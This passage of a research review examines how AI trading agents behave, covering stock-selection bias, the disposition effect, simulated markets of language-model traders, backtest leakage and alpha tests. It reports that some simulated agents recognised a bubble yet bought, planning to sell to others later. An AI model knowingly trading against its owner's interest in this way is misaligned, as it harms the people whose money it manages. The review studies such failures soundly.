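The most obvious explanation is the training data. As CFA Institute's *Attention Bias in AI-Driven Investing* (2026) points out, language models learn from financial writing that is skewed towards stocks with more press coverage, analysts and online discussion. The training data describes Nvidia as a good investment thousands of times and may contain almost nothing about a profitable maker of industrial valves. A model asked for stocks likely to beat the market therefore tends to name the better-known company.

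Models from several companies show this preference. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) tested seven models, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and found that they consistently favoured particular investments, such as Apple stock. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) gave models balanced arguments for and against buying and found that most still leaned towards large companies. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, by Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, asked 32 models for portfolios for 64 imaginary investors. The advice was generally suitable, but some results were consistent with home bias, another preference for the familiar, which leads people to invest too much in their own country.

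What a model reads when deciding can add to the tilt. *Fin-Bias* (2026) gave models long reports by stock analysts and found that the models' conclusions matched the analyst's rating significantly more often when the report included it. It also tested the models with fake opinions. Larger and more advanced models did not reliably reason more independently, so a better model may not solve this.

The owner's attention can also influence an agent through the questions the owner asks. Hirshleifer's research on online investment forums found that AI use on Reddit's WallStreetBets tended to rise after surges in retail buying, and that higher trading volume and volatility followed. If people turn to AI once a stock is already popular, other investors have in effect chosen which stock the model will assess. An agent asked "Should I buy this?" about a stock that has just doubled may give a careful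 answer, but it has only that stock to consider.

### Whether prompts, screening rules or filings reduce the tilt

In early tests, Carlin and colleagues found that the wording and tone of their prompts did not change the models' answers. The explicit limit on beta did change them, but the models kept choosing portfolios near the top of the permitted range. A limit on beta also doesn't restrict how well known the companies are, so a model can meet it with 20 famous ones.

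Asking for something other than market-beating stocks makes a larger difference. In *AI Financial Advice*, a representative sample of people wrote their own requests for help with spending and investing, and GPT-5.2's answers would have moved them towards diversified stock funds. Models can evidently give the standard advice to diversify, but a request for market-beating stocks leaves little room for it.

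Real investors seem to follow such advice. In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of Mezzi, a US wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, using data that linked their conversations to their trades. Baldinger compared changes in investments among customers who adopted the assistant at different times and found that adoption raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced the expected return that customers gave up through poor diversification by 0.43 percentage points a year on average, and by 1.01 points for those who had been least diversified.

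These results seriously challenge the idea that AI simply amplifies people's interest in popular stocks. Gupta, who supervised the research, contrasts them in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) with finance professors' limited success in getting the public to buy index funds. But Mezzi's customers received advice and then decided for themselves. They had also joined a platform that analyzes all their accounts together, which encourages questions about retirement, tax and overall risk. Someone who opens an agentic account is more likely to ask for winning stocks, and so to get a portfolio like those Carlin and colleagues collected.

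An owner who wants individual stocks can cap each company at 5% of the portfolio. That would cut the Nvidia holding by about three-quarters, but the agent might put the money into other chip makers unless the owner also caps each industry. Caps reduce the damage from a bad choice, but they don't change which companies the agent considers.

A screening rule can change that if ordinary software applies it before the model suggests any names. For example, a program could take every US company worth more than $2 billion with growing profits and modest debt, pick 50 at random and pass only those to the model. The model might still pick the most famous of the 50, so the program could also replace the names with numbers. The minimum size matters too, because avoiding famous companies can lead an agent to small stocks that are just as much in the news. Robinhood's sample instruction to read the news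 and find little-known AI suppliers would steer an agent away from Nvidia, but possibly into the small, newly discussed stocks that did badly after herding episodes.

Official filings cover companies more evenly than news does, because companies listed on US exchanges must publish regular financial reports whether or not journalists take an interest. These reports also contain no analyst's rating for a model to copy, and the results in *Fin-Bias* suggest that removing such opinions helps a model judge a company more independently. But filings can't correct the choice of which company to judge. An agent that starts with Nvidia, reads its annual report and then buys the stock still hasn't considered several thousand other companies.

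## Selling winners and keeping losers: whether automation removes the habit

The disposition effect is the tendency to sell holdings that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. An investor who needs $500 and owns one stock that is up 20% and another that is down 20% is more likely to sell the one that is up. Selling it feels like taking a profit, while selling the other would mean admitting a mistake.

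The price an investor paid for a stock does not help predict how the stock will perform. It can affect their tax bill, but tax is usually a reason to sell losers and keep winners, since a loss can often be set against other gains. The habit therefore makes sense only if losers tend to recover and winners tend to fall back.

Researchers measure the effect by comparing the proportion of gains realised (PGR) with the proportion of losses realised (PLR):

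PGR = gains realised / (gains realised + paper gains)

PLR = losses realised / (losses realised + paper losses)

disposition effect = PGR − PLR

Selling a stock realises the gain or loss, which until then exists only on paper. Suppose an investor holds five stocks that have gained and five that have lost, and sells two winners and one loser. The proportion of gains realised (PGR) is 2/5, or 40%, and the proportion of losses realised (PLR) is 1/5, or 20%. The disposition effect is the difference, 20 percentage points. Counting sales alone would mislead in a rising market, when most holdings are winners. An investor with eight winners and two losers who sells four winners and one loser has sold half of each, so their disposition effect is zero.

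### How strong the habit is in people

In *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, Odean (1998) reconstructed the daily portfolios of customers at a US discount broker from 1987 to 1993. He counted an unsold stock as a paper gain only if its lowest price that day was above the customer's average purchase price, and as a paper loss only if its highest price was below it. Customers realised gains at a much higher rate than losses, except in December, when many sold losers for tax reasons. Neither a wish to rebalance nor the higher cost of trading low-priced shares explained the pattern.

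The winners that Odean's investors sold went on to beat the losers they kept by about 3.4 percentage points a year, according to *Navigating Through Fear and Greed* (Yeung, Liu and colleagues, 2026). On a small account this is not much money. An investor who sells a $340 winner instead of a $340 loser gives up about $12 over the next year, before tax.

Yeung and colleagues studied 189,530 Chinese retail investors from July 2013 to February 2016, when the Shanghai index rose from about 2,000 to 5,000 and then fell to 2,700. These investors realised 12.4% of their gains and 8.3% of their losses, a gap (the disposition effect) of 4.1 percentage points. The effect was about 10% larger for investors with two standard deviations more past losses of over 5%, and about 10% smaller for those with two standard deviations more past gains of that size. These differences were largest among younger and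 poorer investors.

*The Portfolio-Driven Disposition Effect* (An, Engelberg and colleagues, 2024) found in both US and Chinese data that the disposition effect is large when an investor's whole portfolio is down and much weaker when it is up. If people turn to an agent after a bad year, their own selling decisions may be at their worst, which would make it easier for the agent to improve on them.

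### What fixed algorithms and robo-advisers changed

Most of the evidence that automation helps comes from software that follows a fixed calculation, and that evidence predates the AI agents that brokers introduced in 2026. *Human vs. Machine* used Copenhagen Stock Exchange records to compare professional day traders who traded by hand with those who used algorithms. The disposition effect, the habit of selling winners and keeping losers, was substantial among the humans and virtually zero among the algorithms, and it hurt trading performance. Automated trading can therefore be free of the habit, though professionals who build algorithms may differ in other ways from those who don't.

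Retail investors can also benefit from software that only gives advice. Back, Morana and Spann (2023), in *When do robo-advisors make us better investors?*, ran experiments in which people traded assets over several rounds for real money. Access to a robo-adviser reduced the disposition effect, mainly by making people more willing to sell their losers. The benefit was smaller when the adviser had a name and chatted in ordinary language, because people asked it for advice less often. When the advice arrived automatically, the human-like design made no difference. An agent that trades unattended doesn't need its owner to ask for advice, so naming it, as Robinhood's customers can, should do less harm.

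Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023), in *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, gave participants longer to get used to an algorithm. Participants traded three invented stocks three times a day for three weeks. They spent one week trading alone, one with an algorithm, and the third in whichever way they preferred. Each stock was in either a good state, in which its price tended to rise, or a bad one, in which it tended to fall, so a stock that had risen was more likely to be worth keeping. One algorithm estimated the probability that each stock was in its good state and traded accordingly, while another blocked all trades. Only some participants could override the algorithm.

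The disposition effect was lower with an algorithm, even one that only blocked trades and even when participants could override it. Part of the reduction is automatic, because participants can't sell winners while they are blocked from trading. The override result is more useful because it suggests that an owner who approves each trade, as Robinhood's built-in agents require by default, could still get some of the benefit.

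Most participants nevertheless chose to trade without the algorithm in the third week. Even the best algorithm made the right decision only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing, so participants could learn little about its quality from a week of results. People who had done well on their own were less likely to adopt it, and some who turned it down thought, wrongly, that it had done worse than they had. Among participants who had just traded alone, those with a smaller disposition effect were more likely to adopt the algorithm. If the same is true of agentic accounts, the customers who open them will have less of this habit to correct than those who don't.

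*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied real accounts at an Indian broker that introduced a portfolio optimiser in July 2015. The tool used three years of daily prices to calculate the mix of stocks with the best return for its risk, and let customers place the necessary trades with one click. Before using it, customers had a disposition effect of about 2 percentage points. Afterwards it was about 0.6 points lower, a fall of roughly 30%.

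The broker's staff had also phoned customers to promote the optimiser, so D'Acunto and colleagues could do better than comparing customers before and after they used it. They compared customers who answered and used the optimiser during the call with customers who didn't pick up when staff called the same day. The disposition effect fell more among those who used it. This comparison still isn't fully random, because customers who answered could choose whether to try the optimiser.

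The financial benefits varied with how many stocks customers already held. Those with one or two roughly doubled that number, and their returns improved relative to the market. Those with more than ten traded more and paid more in fees, but their returns didn't improve. All groups became less prone to the disposition effect, so reducing the habit wasn't enough to raise returns for customers who were already well diversified. The median user ran the optimiser only once, while an agent may make selling decisions every day.

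### A market made up of language models

The same result may not hold for a language model. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built simulated stock markets in which every trader was a language model. They used 14 models from 2024 and 2025, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek. Some markets had 20 copies of a single model, and others had 12 copies each of two models.

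Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares of a single stock. After three practice rounds, it traded for 20 rounds, aiming to end with as much money as possible. In each round, it received recent prices and a record of its own trades, wrote down its plans and lessons, forecast the price and submitted orders. All trades in a round then took place at the single price that allowed the most shares to change hands. Agents could not borrow or bet on the price falling.

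Ouyang and Sui designed the stock so that its correct price never changed. Each round, cash earned 5% interest and each share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0 units, averaging 0.7. At a price of 14, the average dividend equals the interest on the same amount of cash (0.05 × 14 = 0.7). After the last round, they bought back every share for 14. The agents' instructions included all of this, along with the fact that the stock was always worth 14.

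Many of them still paid far more. On average, the price rose well above 14 in the early rounds and later came back down, as it often does when people play this game. The size of the bubble varied enormously between models:

| Model trading with copies of itself | Typical distance of the price from 14 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 |
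| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 |
| Grok 3 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Less than 0.1 |

These distances are the square roots of the average squared errors in the paper. The newer Llama and Gemini models did much better than the older ones, but Claude 3.7 did slightly worse than Claude 3.5, so a newer model isn't always safer. Mixing in a steadier model often made the bubble smaller, but in some markets the price strayed about as far as with the more bubble-prone model alone.

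The agents' forecasts help explain the bubbles. After the price rose 10% in one round, agents expected a return over the next ten rounds that was about 4 to 6 percentage points higher than otherwise. They were *extrapolating*, or expecting recent price changes to continue. Extrapolating can be reasonable in a bubble, because prices can keep rising for a while, but these agents knew that the stock would be worth exactly 14 at the end.

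The AI agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors, who often expect a stock to rise but do nothing about it. Some agents recognised the bubble and bought anyway. When the price was above 14, they more often wrote in their notes that the stock was overpriced and that they planned to sell it to someone else later.

### How convincing the disposition effect in AI agents is

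In the same markets, agents were more likely to sell when they had a gain. If the last price was above an agent's average purchase price, the chance that it tried to sell more shares than it bought was 3.9 to 5.0 percentage points higher. After accounting for the agent's own price forecasts, the difference was 1.6 to 3.3 points. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the models learned a human bias from their training text.

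Some of this selling may have been good trading. Ouyang and Sui gave the four starting shares a purchase price of 14, which was also their true value. An agent that had bought no more shares therefore had a gain only when the stock was overpriced, which is when it should sell. The researchers controlled for the agent's forecasts, but not for how far the price was above 14. The same problem arises in research on people. *When the disposition effect proves to be rational*, an experiment with 193 professional traders, notes that most earlier studies used markets in which prices do not tend to return to an average. Where prices do tend to return to an average, selling winners can be sensible.

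The market also had only one stock, so no agent had to choose between selling a winner and selling a loser. The estimate combines all 14 models, so an owner can't use it to tell which models to avoid. When DeepSeek V3 traded with copies of itself, the price hardly moved, so those agents had almost no gains or losses to react to and can have contributed very little to the estimate.

Other evidence is mixed. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) used a language model to decide when simulated traders buy and sell because it reproduces people's aversion to losses. But *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* found that agents in live cryptocurrency trading often held winning positions until the gain had gone, which is almost the opposite of selling winners too early. So past gains and losses can influence language models, but it isn't clear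 how strongly, or whether today's models would usually sell winners too soon.

Telling a model to avoid the habit may not be enough. Ouyang and Sui gave agents prompts that discouraged particular biases and compared the resulting market prices. Without such a prompt, the average price appears to have been 16.96. A prompt against extrapolation lowered it to 14.73, close to the correct price. With a prompt against the disposition effect, it was 16.45, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. However, the price is a poor test of the second prompt, because agents that sell their winners early tend to hold a bubble down, and stopping them from doing so could even raise the price. The experiment doesn't show whether the prompt made agents more willing to sell at a loss.

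It is also unclear whether a general chatbot helps people who make their own decisions. *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?* (Aamodt and colleagues, 2025) is a registered trial planned for 294 investors from an online community. Participants trade six invented assets over 14 rounds, either alone, with ChatGPT available, or with ChatGPT and ready-made prompts that explain the game and each new situation. The registry entry has no results. The trial can reliably detect only a difference of about 14 percentage points or more, so it could miss a smaller benefit.

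### Where the purchase price enters the decision

The results for fixed algorithms and language models conflict less than they seem to. The Indian optimiser calculated its portfolio from past price movements, without using the price the customer had paid. A fixed program uses the purchase price only if someone writes it in. A language model may take the purchase price into account whenever it is in the model's input, because the model has learned from many people's discussions of whether to lock in a profit or wait to break even. Ouyang and Sui's agents had trading records that showed their purchase prices, and an agent connected to Robinhood can look up its owner's order history.

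So the owner of a standing rule should check whether it mentions the purchase price and, if it does, how it uses that price. "Sell any stock that falls out of the 500 largest companies" treats winners and losers alike. "Sell anything that is up 10%, and keep the rest until it breaks even" is the disposition effect written as an instruction, because it sells winners and keeps losers. Software following this rule will never sell a stock at a loss, though a person occasionally might.

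A rule that refers to the purchase price can also work against the habit. A *stop-loss order* automatically sells a stock if it falls to a set price, for example 15% below what the owner paid, and a *take-gain order* sells it if it rises to a set price. *The disposition effect*, by Powell, describes an experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues in which binding orders of this kind reduced the disposition effect, but reminding people of their own selling plans did not. This favours software that sells automatically over software that alerts the owner, provided that the agent follows the rule. But on a volatile stock, a stop-loss set close to the purchase price can trigger repeated sales that cost more in spreads than the habit did.

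With an open mandate, the broker or owner could keep the purchase price out of the model's input. Hiding it from people reduced their disposition effect by about 25% in a laboratory experiment that Powell cites. People may remember roughly what they paid, but a model without stored notes or access to past orders would have no record of the price. The agent needs the purchase price to plan for tax, but a separate program could calculate the tax on each possible sale and pass on only that figure. Because the tax figure would still hint at whether the stock had gained, this would weaken the influence of the purchase price but not remove it.

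Brokers could also test directly whether a model reacts to the purchase price. They could show it the same account many times, with a stock now trading at $50, and change only the price the owner had paid, using $40 in half of the runs and $60 in the other half. They would tell the model that no tax applies, which leaves no good reason to treat the two cases differently. If the model sold more often when the owner had paid $40, it would show the disposition effect. At a tenth of a cent per call, a thousand runs would cost $1.

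## Whether agents can pick investments that beat the market

An agent could save its owner money by trading less or selling losers more readily, yet choose stocks no better than chance. To beat the market, it has to keep finding stocks that are worth more than their price and gain enough from them to cover its costs. Many AI agents have beaten an index for a few weeks or months. Some may have chosen well, but others may have been lucky, taken more risk in a rising market, or benefited from a flawed test that gave them information no real trader would have had.

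### Splitting a return into exposure and alpha

The earlier formula for alpha used the market as its only factor. A fuller version also accounts for styles of stock that tend to rise and fall together. Wang uses four factors:

agent's return − cash return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum

Each factor is the difference between two returns. The market factor is the return of SPY, an S&P 500 fund, minus the return of cash. The size factor is the return of small companies minus that of SPY, the growth factor is the return of the Nasdaq 100 minus that of SPY, and the momentum factor is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. The regression finds the exposures to these factors, b₁ to b₄, that best fit the agent's daily returns. Alpha is the average return that the factors don't account for.

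Suppose an agent beats cash by 14 percentage points in a year when the market beats cash by 8:

| Factor | Factor's return (points) | Agent's exposure | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 8 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Size | −3 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Growth | 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Momentum | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 14.2 |

The agent beat the market by six percentage points, but its alpha was −0.2, meaning that a mix of low-cost funds with the same exposures would have earned slightly more. The agent held large, fast-growing companies that had recently done well, and such companies did well again that year.

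Even a positive alpha can be luck. Researchers usually want an alpha to be at least about twice its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the estimate. In Wang's tests, which each covered about a year, the standard error was typically 7.2 points, so an agent needed an alpha of about 14% a year to pass. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the length of the record. An agent with a true alpha of 5% a year, which would be excellent, would need about eight years to reach the same threshold, much longer than AI companies keep a model before replacing it.

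### When a test lets the agent see the future

Researchers can test an agent live or in a backtest, which replays past prices and news. In a live test, the agent can't have seen later prices or news, but researchers can't rerun the live test over the same days or add a model released a year later. A backtest can cover as long a period as the researcher likes, but it is valid only if the agent has no information from after the date it is trading on.

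News can easily introduce a leak. Wang shows this with a trading rule that uses no AI. The rule buys a stock for one day after a headline reports that the company beat profit forecasts or raised its outlook. After a miss or a lowered outlook, it shorts the stock, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date. If a headline comes out at 4:05 p.m., the simulated trader can act on it at that day's 4 p.m. closing price, before anyone could have read it. With headlines from 2026 matched this way, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade. When Wang withheld each headline until its publication time and traded at the next market opening, the rule lost 6.7 basis points per trade. On a $1,000 trade, those results equal a gain of $3.20 and a loss of 67 cents.

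The apparent profit came entirely from 178 headlines published after the market closed. Trades on these headlines earned 103.0 basis points each with date matching but lost 8.3 with the correct timing, because the price had already moved by the next opening.

A model may also have memorized the test period during training. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. Its answers were much less accurate for dates after its training data ended.

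Wang therefore ran most tests both with real names and "blind", with codes replacing company names and day numbers replacing dates. Runs with real names returned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but their betas were 0.21 higher. Knowing the names seems to have led the agents to hold more stock rather than choose better stocks. Seeing the names didn't improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts either, although its memory might still help in a different kind of test.

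### No significant alpha in 91 runs

Wang's three periods were the rising market from January to November 2026, the long fall of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. The agents managed a simulated $100,000, chose among 56 large US companies and could hold up to ten at a time. They paid trading costs on every order. The table gives average returns from the blind runs.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
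|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | −3.7% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2% | −5.3% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | −8.4% | 13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | 10.6% |
| SPY | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

All six models beat SPY in 2022, but mainly because they kept more than half their money in cash. None of the 91 runs, blind or named, had a significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return.

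Wang also replaced the stock in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent with no skill would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average, and the agents ranked at the 54th.

The trend-following rule, which buys stocks whose recent average price has risen above their longer-term average, made more money than every agent in both 2020 and 2026. Its 67.4% return in 2020 is inflated, though, because Wang's list contains companies that are among the largest today and so leaves out those that did badly after 2020. Holding equal amounts of all 56 stocks would have returned 40.1% in 2020.

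Two runs of the same model over the same period ended with returns 5.2 percentage points apart on average, even though they differed only in their random seed, a number that sets details such as which code stands for which company. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was 8.7 points. A customer who chooses a model by its return in one contest could easily be choosing the luckier run.

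The agents also timed the 2020 crash badly, selling stocks as the market fell. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March and 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

Reading the news did not help either. The models that traded actively favoured stocks with the most positive news, yet two of them earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines. Giving them headlines about the wrong company lowered returns by 2.2 points on average, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

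The agents were much better at following a rule. In a separate test with nine stocks and funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever market conditions were uncertain or poor. The share of its money in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. The largest drop from a peak was 9.4 points smaller, so an owner who wanted less risk would have got it. The return did not measurably change.

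These were small and mid-size models that answered once per decision, without tools or web searches. Stronger models may do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average return in both 2026 and 2020, but it had only one blind run in each year, so random variation between runs could explain its lead over most of the others. The results also don't show how the models would do with stocks of small companies, whose prices take longer to reflect news.

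### Tests in which agents did better

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on trading shares in 20 large US companies for 82 days from March to June 2025. Holding equal amounts of all 20 returned 0.4%. Eight models beat that, although the paper's abstract describes most models as struggling to do so. The best model earned 2.5%.

Each figure averages three runs, but one model's results had a standard deviation of 3.9 points between runs, nearly twice that lead. Results also depended on which stocks were available, with Kimi-K2 gaining 3.2% when choosing among ten companies and losing 4.6% among five. Every model had a smaller worst loss than the 20-stock portfolio. That could reflect good risk management, but the models started with all their money in cash, so they may have owned less stock.

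In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran agents on live prices for two months. Their test, Agent Market Arena, covers two stocks, Tesla and BioMarin, and two cryptocurrencies. The paper highlights an agent running on GPT-4.1 that gained 40.8% on Tesla, compared with 46.9% from holding the stock, though the agent's returns had smaller swings. The same agent beat holding BioMarin but did worse than holding bitcoin, and the formula for its returns deducts no trading costs. Two months is also very short, and investors should not expect the 962% annual rate that the paper calculates from Tesla's gain over this period.

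Even in a longer test, an agent can beat the market by a wide margin without skill. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) describes Tsinghua University research in which models traded Chinese stocks from January 2024 to April 2026, with the companies' identities hidden. Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3% while the market index returned 36.9%, and Kimi lost 24.2%. According to Wang, the researchers found that most of the agents' returns came from exposure to the overall market and to investment styles.

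#### How much the user's guidance adds

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) compared three ways of using ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to pick stocks. Each month from April 2025 to January 2026, the models scored the 35 companies in Spain's main stock index. The researchers simulated buying the five with the highest scores and selling short the five with the lowest.

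| How the user guided the model | Return above the index, per month | Correct predictions of which stocks would beat the index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Detailed scoring method | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Detailed method, with a person correcting mistakes | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The simple question is closest to what an ordinary customer might type, and its result is too small to distinguish from zero. The other two did better, but the share of correct predictions hardly changed while the return grew almost ninefold, so most of the improvement came from the few stocks at the top and bottom of each list. With only ten months of results, a few lucky picks could have made a large difference.

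These returns are also differences from the index, with no adjustment for style exposure, and the paper doesn't mention deducting trading costs or the cost of borrowing the shares sold short. The third method may also have let in later price information. The portfolio's return counted from the first trading day of the month, but the corrections could continue after that day. The researchers restricted the models to earlier information, but the person correcting them could have known which way prices had started to move.

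The models' mistakes show the risk of leaving an agent unattended. One model analysed the travel technology company Amadeus IT Group using the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire. Others combined earnings from one year with a share price from another. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk report fewer errors in newer models, but they still found some in January 2026.

Official filings helped most with the simple question, raising its monthly figure from about 0.4% to 1.0%. They lowered the figures for the two detailed methods, partly because DeepSeek often failed to read long documents in full.

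#### A daily alpha of 0.18%

The most impressive evidence of stock-picking skill comes from *Autonomous Market Intelligence*. Every night, the study used the latest version of a leading US model, with web search, to rate about 1,000 large US companies. It recorded the ratings before the market opened, so the model couldn't have known how the stocks would perform. A hypothetical portfolio held the 20 highest-rated stocks and was updated each morning.

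From April 2025 to January 2026, this portfolio returned about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. The paper reports an alpha of 0.184% a day, or about 46% a year, after adjusting for six factors. The model did not reliably identify stocks that would do badly.

The paper's tables give a different alpha, 0.334% a day. They also show an average return above cash of 0.37% a day, which would compound to more than 70% over the 158 trading days. The reported total return of 50% therefore fits the other, lower alpha better.

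Even the lower figure may partly reflect market exposure. The paper reports a beta of only about 0.3, which is surprisingly low for a portfolio when the model's top picks included Broadcom and Nvidia. The portfolio's returns are measured from open to open, while standard factor data are measured from close to close. If the researchers used the standard data, this mismatch would make the estimated beta too low, and part of the market's gains would be counted as alpha. If the true beta were 1.2, for example, about 0.12 of the 0.18 percentage points would come from the market. The standard factors may also miss gains that AI-related companies shared during this period.

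Trading costs are a smaller problem, at least for the stocks of large companies. On an average day, 57% of the stocks on the list were new. If the same share of the money moved each day, the portfolio would trade about 115% of its value daily, counting purchases and sales. Costs of five basis points per dollar traded would reduce the reported alpha by almost a third, and costs of 16 basis points would eliminate it.

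The ratings would be expensive for a small investor. Even at a tenth of a cent each, rating 1,000 companies every trading day would cost about $250 a year, and ratings that involve web searches are likely to cost much more.

This result deserves more weight than those from the two-month contests because the researchers recorded every rating in advance and covered many stocks. Still, it comes from ten months in a rising market. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026), written from a hedge fund's perspective, recommends testing over at least one full cycle of rising and falling prices.

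#### What professional investors gain

Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and wealthy people, may already be profiting from AI. In *Generative AI and Asset Management* (2024), Sheng, Sun and colleagues estimated that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns two to four percentage points a year higher than those that didn't. They attributed the gain partly to the funds' AI specialists. This is better evidence that AI helps experts invest than that an agent set up by a customer in a phone app would beat the market. It also suggests that some of the investors trading against retail agents use AI too.

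### Who would be on the losing side

In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), the economist William Sharpe explained why investors can't all beat the market. Suppose all shares together are worth $100 billion. Index funds own $40 billion of them, in the same proportions as the market, and active investors own the rest. If the market rises 10%, the total gain is $10 billion. Index funds gain $4 billion, which leaves $6 billion for the active investors, or 10% of their $60 billion.

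Before costs, the average dollar in active investments earns the same return as the market. If the market returns 10% a year, active investing costs 1% and an index fund costs 0.1%, active investors end up with 9.0% on average and index investors with 9.9%. One active investor can beat the active average only if another falls below it. There are small exceptions in practice, because index funds have to trade when companies issue shares or join an index, and active investors can sometimes profit from those trades.

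This doesn't stop retail investors from beating the market as a group, since they are only some of the active investors. If they own $20 billion and beat the market by two percentage points, they gain an extra $400 million, and the other active investors, who own $40 billion, trail the market by one point. Welch found that Robinhood's customers did beat the market as a group, so other investors must have trailed it.

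If every retail investor used the same agent, they would all want to buy the same stocks at the same time, so they couldn't buy from one another. They would have to buy from professional investors and trading firms, many with better data, faster connections and stronger models. The agent's users could keep beating the market only if these professionals kept selling for too little. Today, someone using an agent might profit from other retail investors who rush into the day's biggest movers, since those stocks tend to do badly afterwards. That source of profit would disappear if everyone delegated to the same careful agent, because retail investors would no longer make that mistake.

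A trading advantage can shrink well before every trader has it. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2026) found that a language model's ratings of headlines predicted later price changes, especially for small companies, but that the returns from trading on those ratings fell as more people adopted language models. They attribute the decline to the first traders to act on a headline, who move the price and leave less profit for those who follow. Other market changes over the same years could also have contributed.

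Wang found that GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of headlines about large companies were only slightly better than chance at ranking the next day's returns. Trading on the ratings meant replacing 82% of the top-rated stocks every day, and costs of just 2.7 basis points on each purchase or sale would have eliminated the gain. The advantage may be larger for small companies, but their shares also cost more to trade.

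Sharpe's arithmetic limits only the gains from choosing better than other investors. If an agent gets its owner to trade less, the owner keeps money that would have gone to brokers and trading firms. If it persuades the owner to hold 500 companies instead of three, the owner takes less risk for about the same expected return. All retail investors could get both benefits at the same time.

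## How the owner's instructions and settings shape the result

An owner can delegate execution, judgement or both. A standing rule such as "put $200 into an index fund on the first of every month" delegates only execution, because the owner has decided what to buy and when. An open mandate such as "grow this money" delegates judgement as well. Many instructions fall in between. Someone who writes "buy whatever is rising fastest, with as much borrowed money as you can" has made the most important decision, though the agent will pick the stocks.

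Agents are better at following instructions than at choosing stocks. In Wang's tests they showed no significant skill at choosing stocks, but they reliably followed a rule to hold more cash. This helps an owner with a sensible plan, who might otherwise skip a monthly purchase when the market is falling. It can be disastrous for an owner with a bad plan, because the agent keeps trading when a person might stop. Suppose a strategy loses 0.5% of the account per trade on average. A person who gives up after ten trades has lost about 5%, while an agent that carries on for 200 trades has lost about 63%.

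### A tournament with real money

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* has the largest public record of what happens when owners choose the settings and agents do the trading. It covers two systems built by the authors' company, DX Research Group. One was a 21-day tournament in February and March 2026. Owners deposited ether, a major cryptocurrency, into 3,505 accounts, and AI agents used it to trade 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies based on jokes or internet trends. Owners set five sliders from 1 to 5 (trading activity, risk, trade size, holding style and diversification) and could add written instructions, but they could not choose trades themselves. Every agent ran on the same model, Qwen3-235B.

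The median account ended with 0.492 times its deposit, and 16.2% of accounts made a profit. Yet owners withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ether they deposited, so as a group they lost no more than 8%. Larger accounts may have done better than small ones, and some owners probably withdrew money their agents had not spent. As with Robinhood's customers, the group's result is a poor guide to the typical member's.

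We can't infer from these losses how an agent would do with shares. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so about 15 complete rounds of buying and selling would halve an account even if prices never moved. The tournament also regularly eliminated the least valuable coin. Most owners were clearly worse off than if they had left their ether alone, but since nobody traded by hand, we can't tell whether they would have done better trading the same coins themselves.

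The settings did change what the agents did. Agents traded on 2.8% of their checks at the lowest activity setting and 16.8% at the highest, according to *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the tournament by the same group. An agent that ran continuously made about 300 checks a day, so it would make roughly 8 trades a day at the lowest setting and 50 at the highest. The trade size slider had a larger effect. Agents spent about 2% of their available ether per purchase at the lowest setting and about 95% at the highest.

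### Concrete instructions and vague ones

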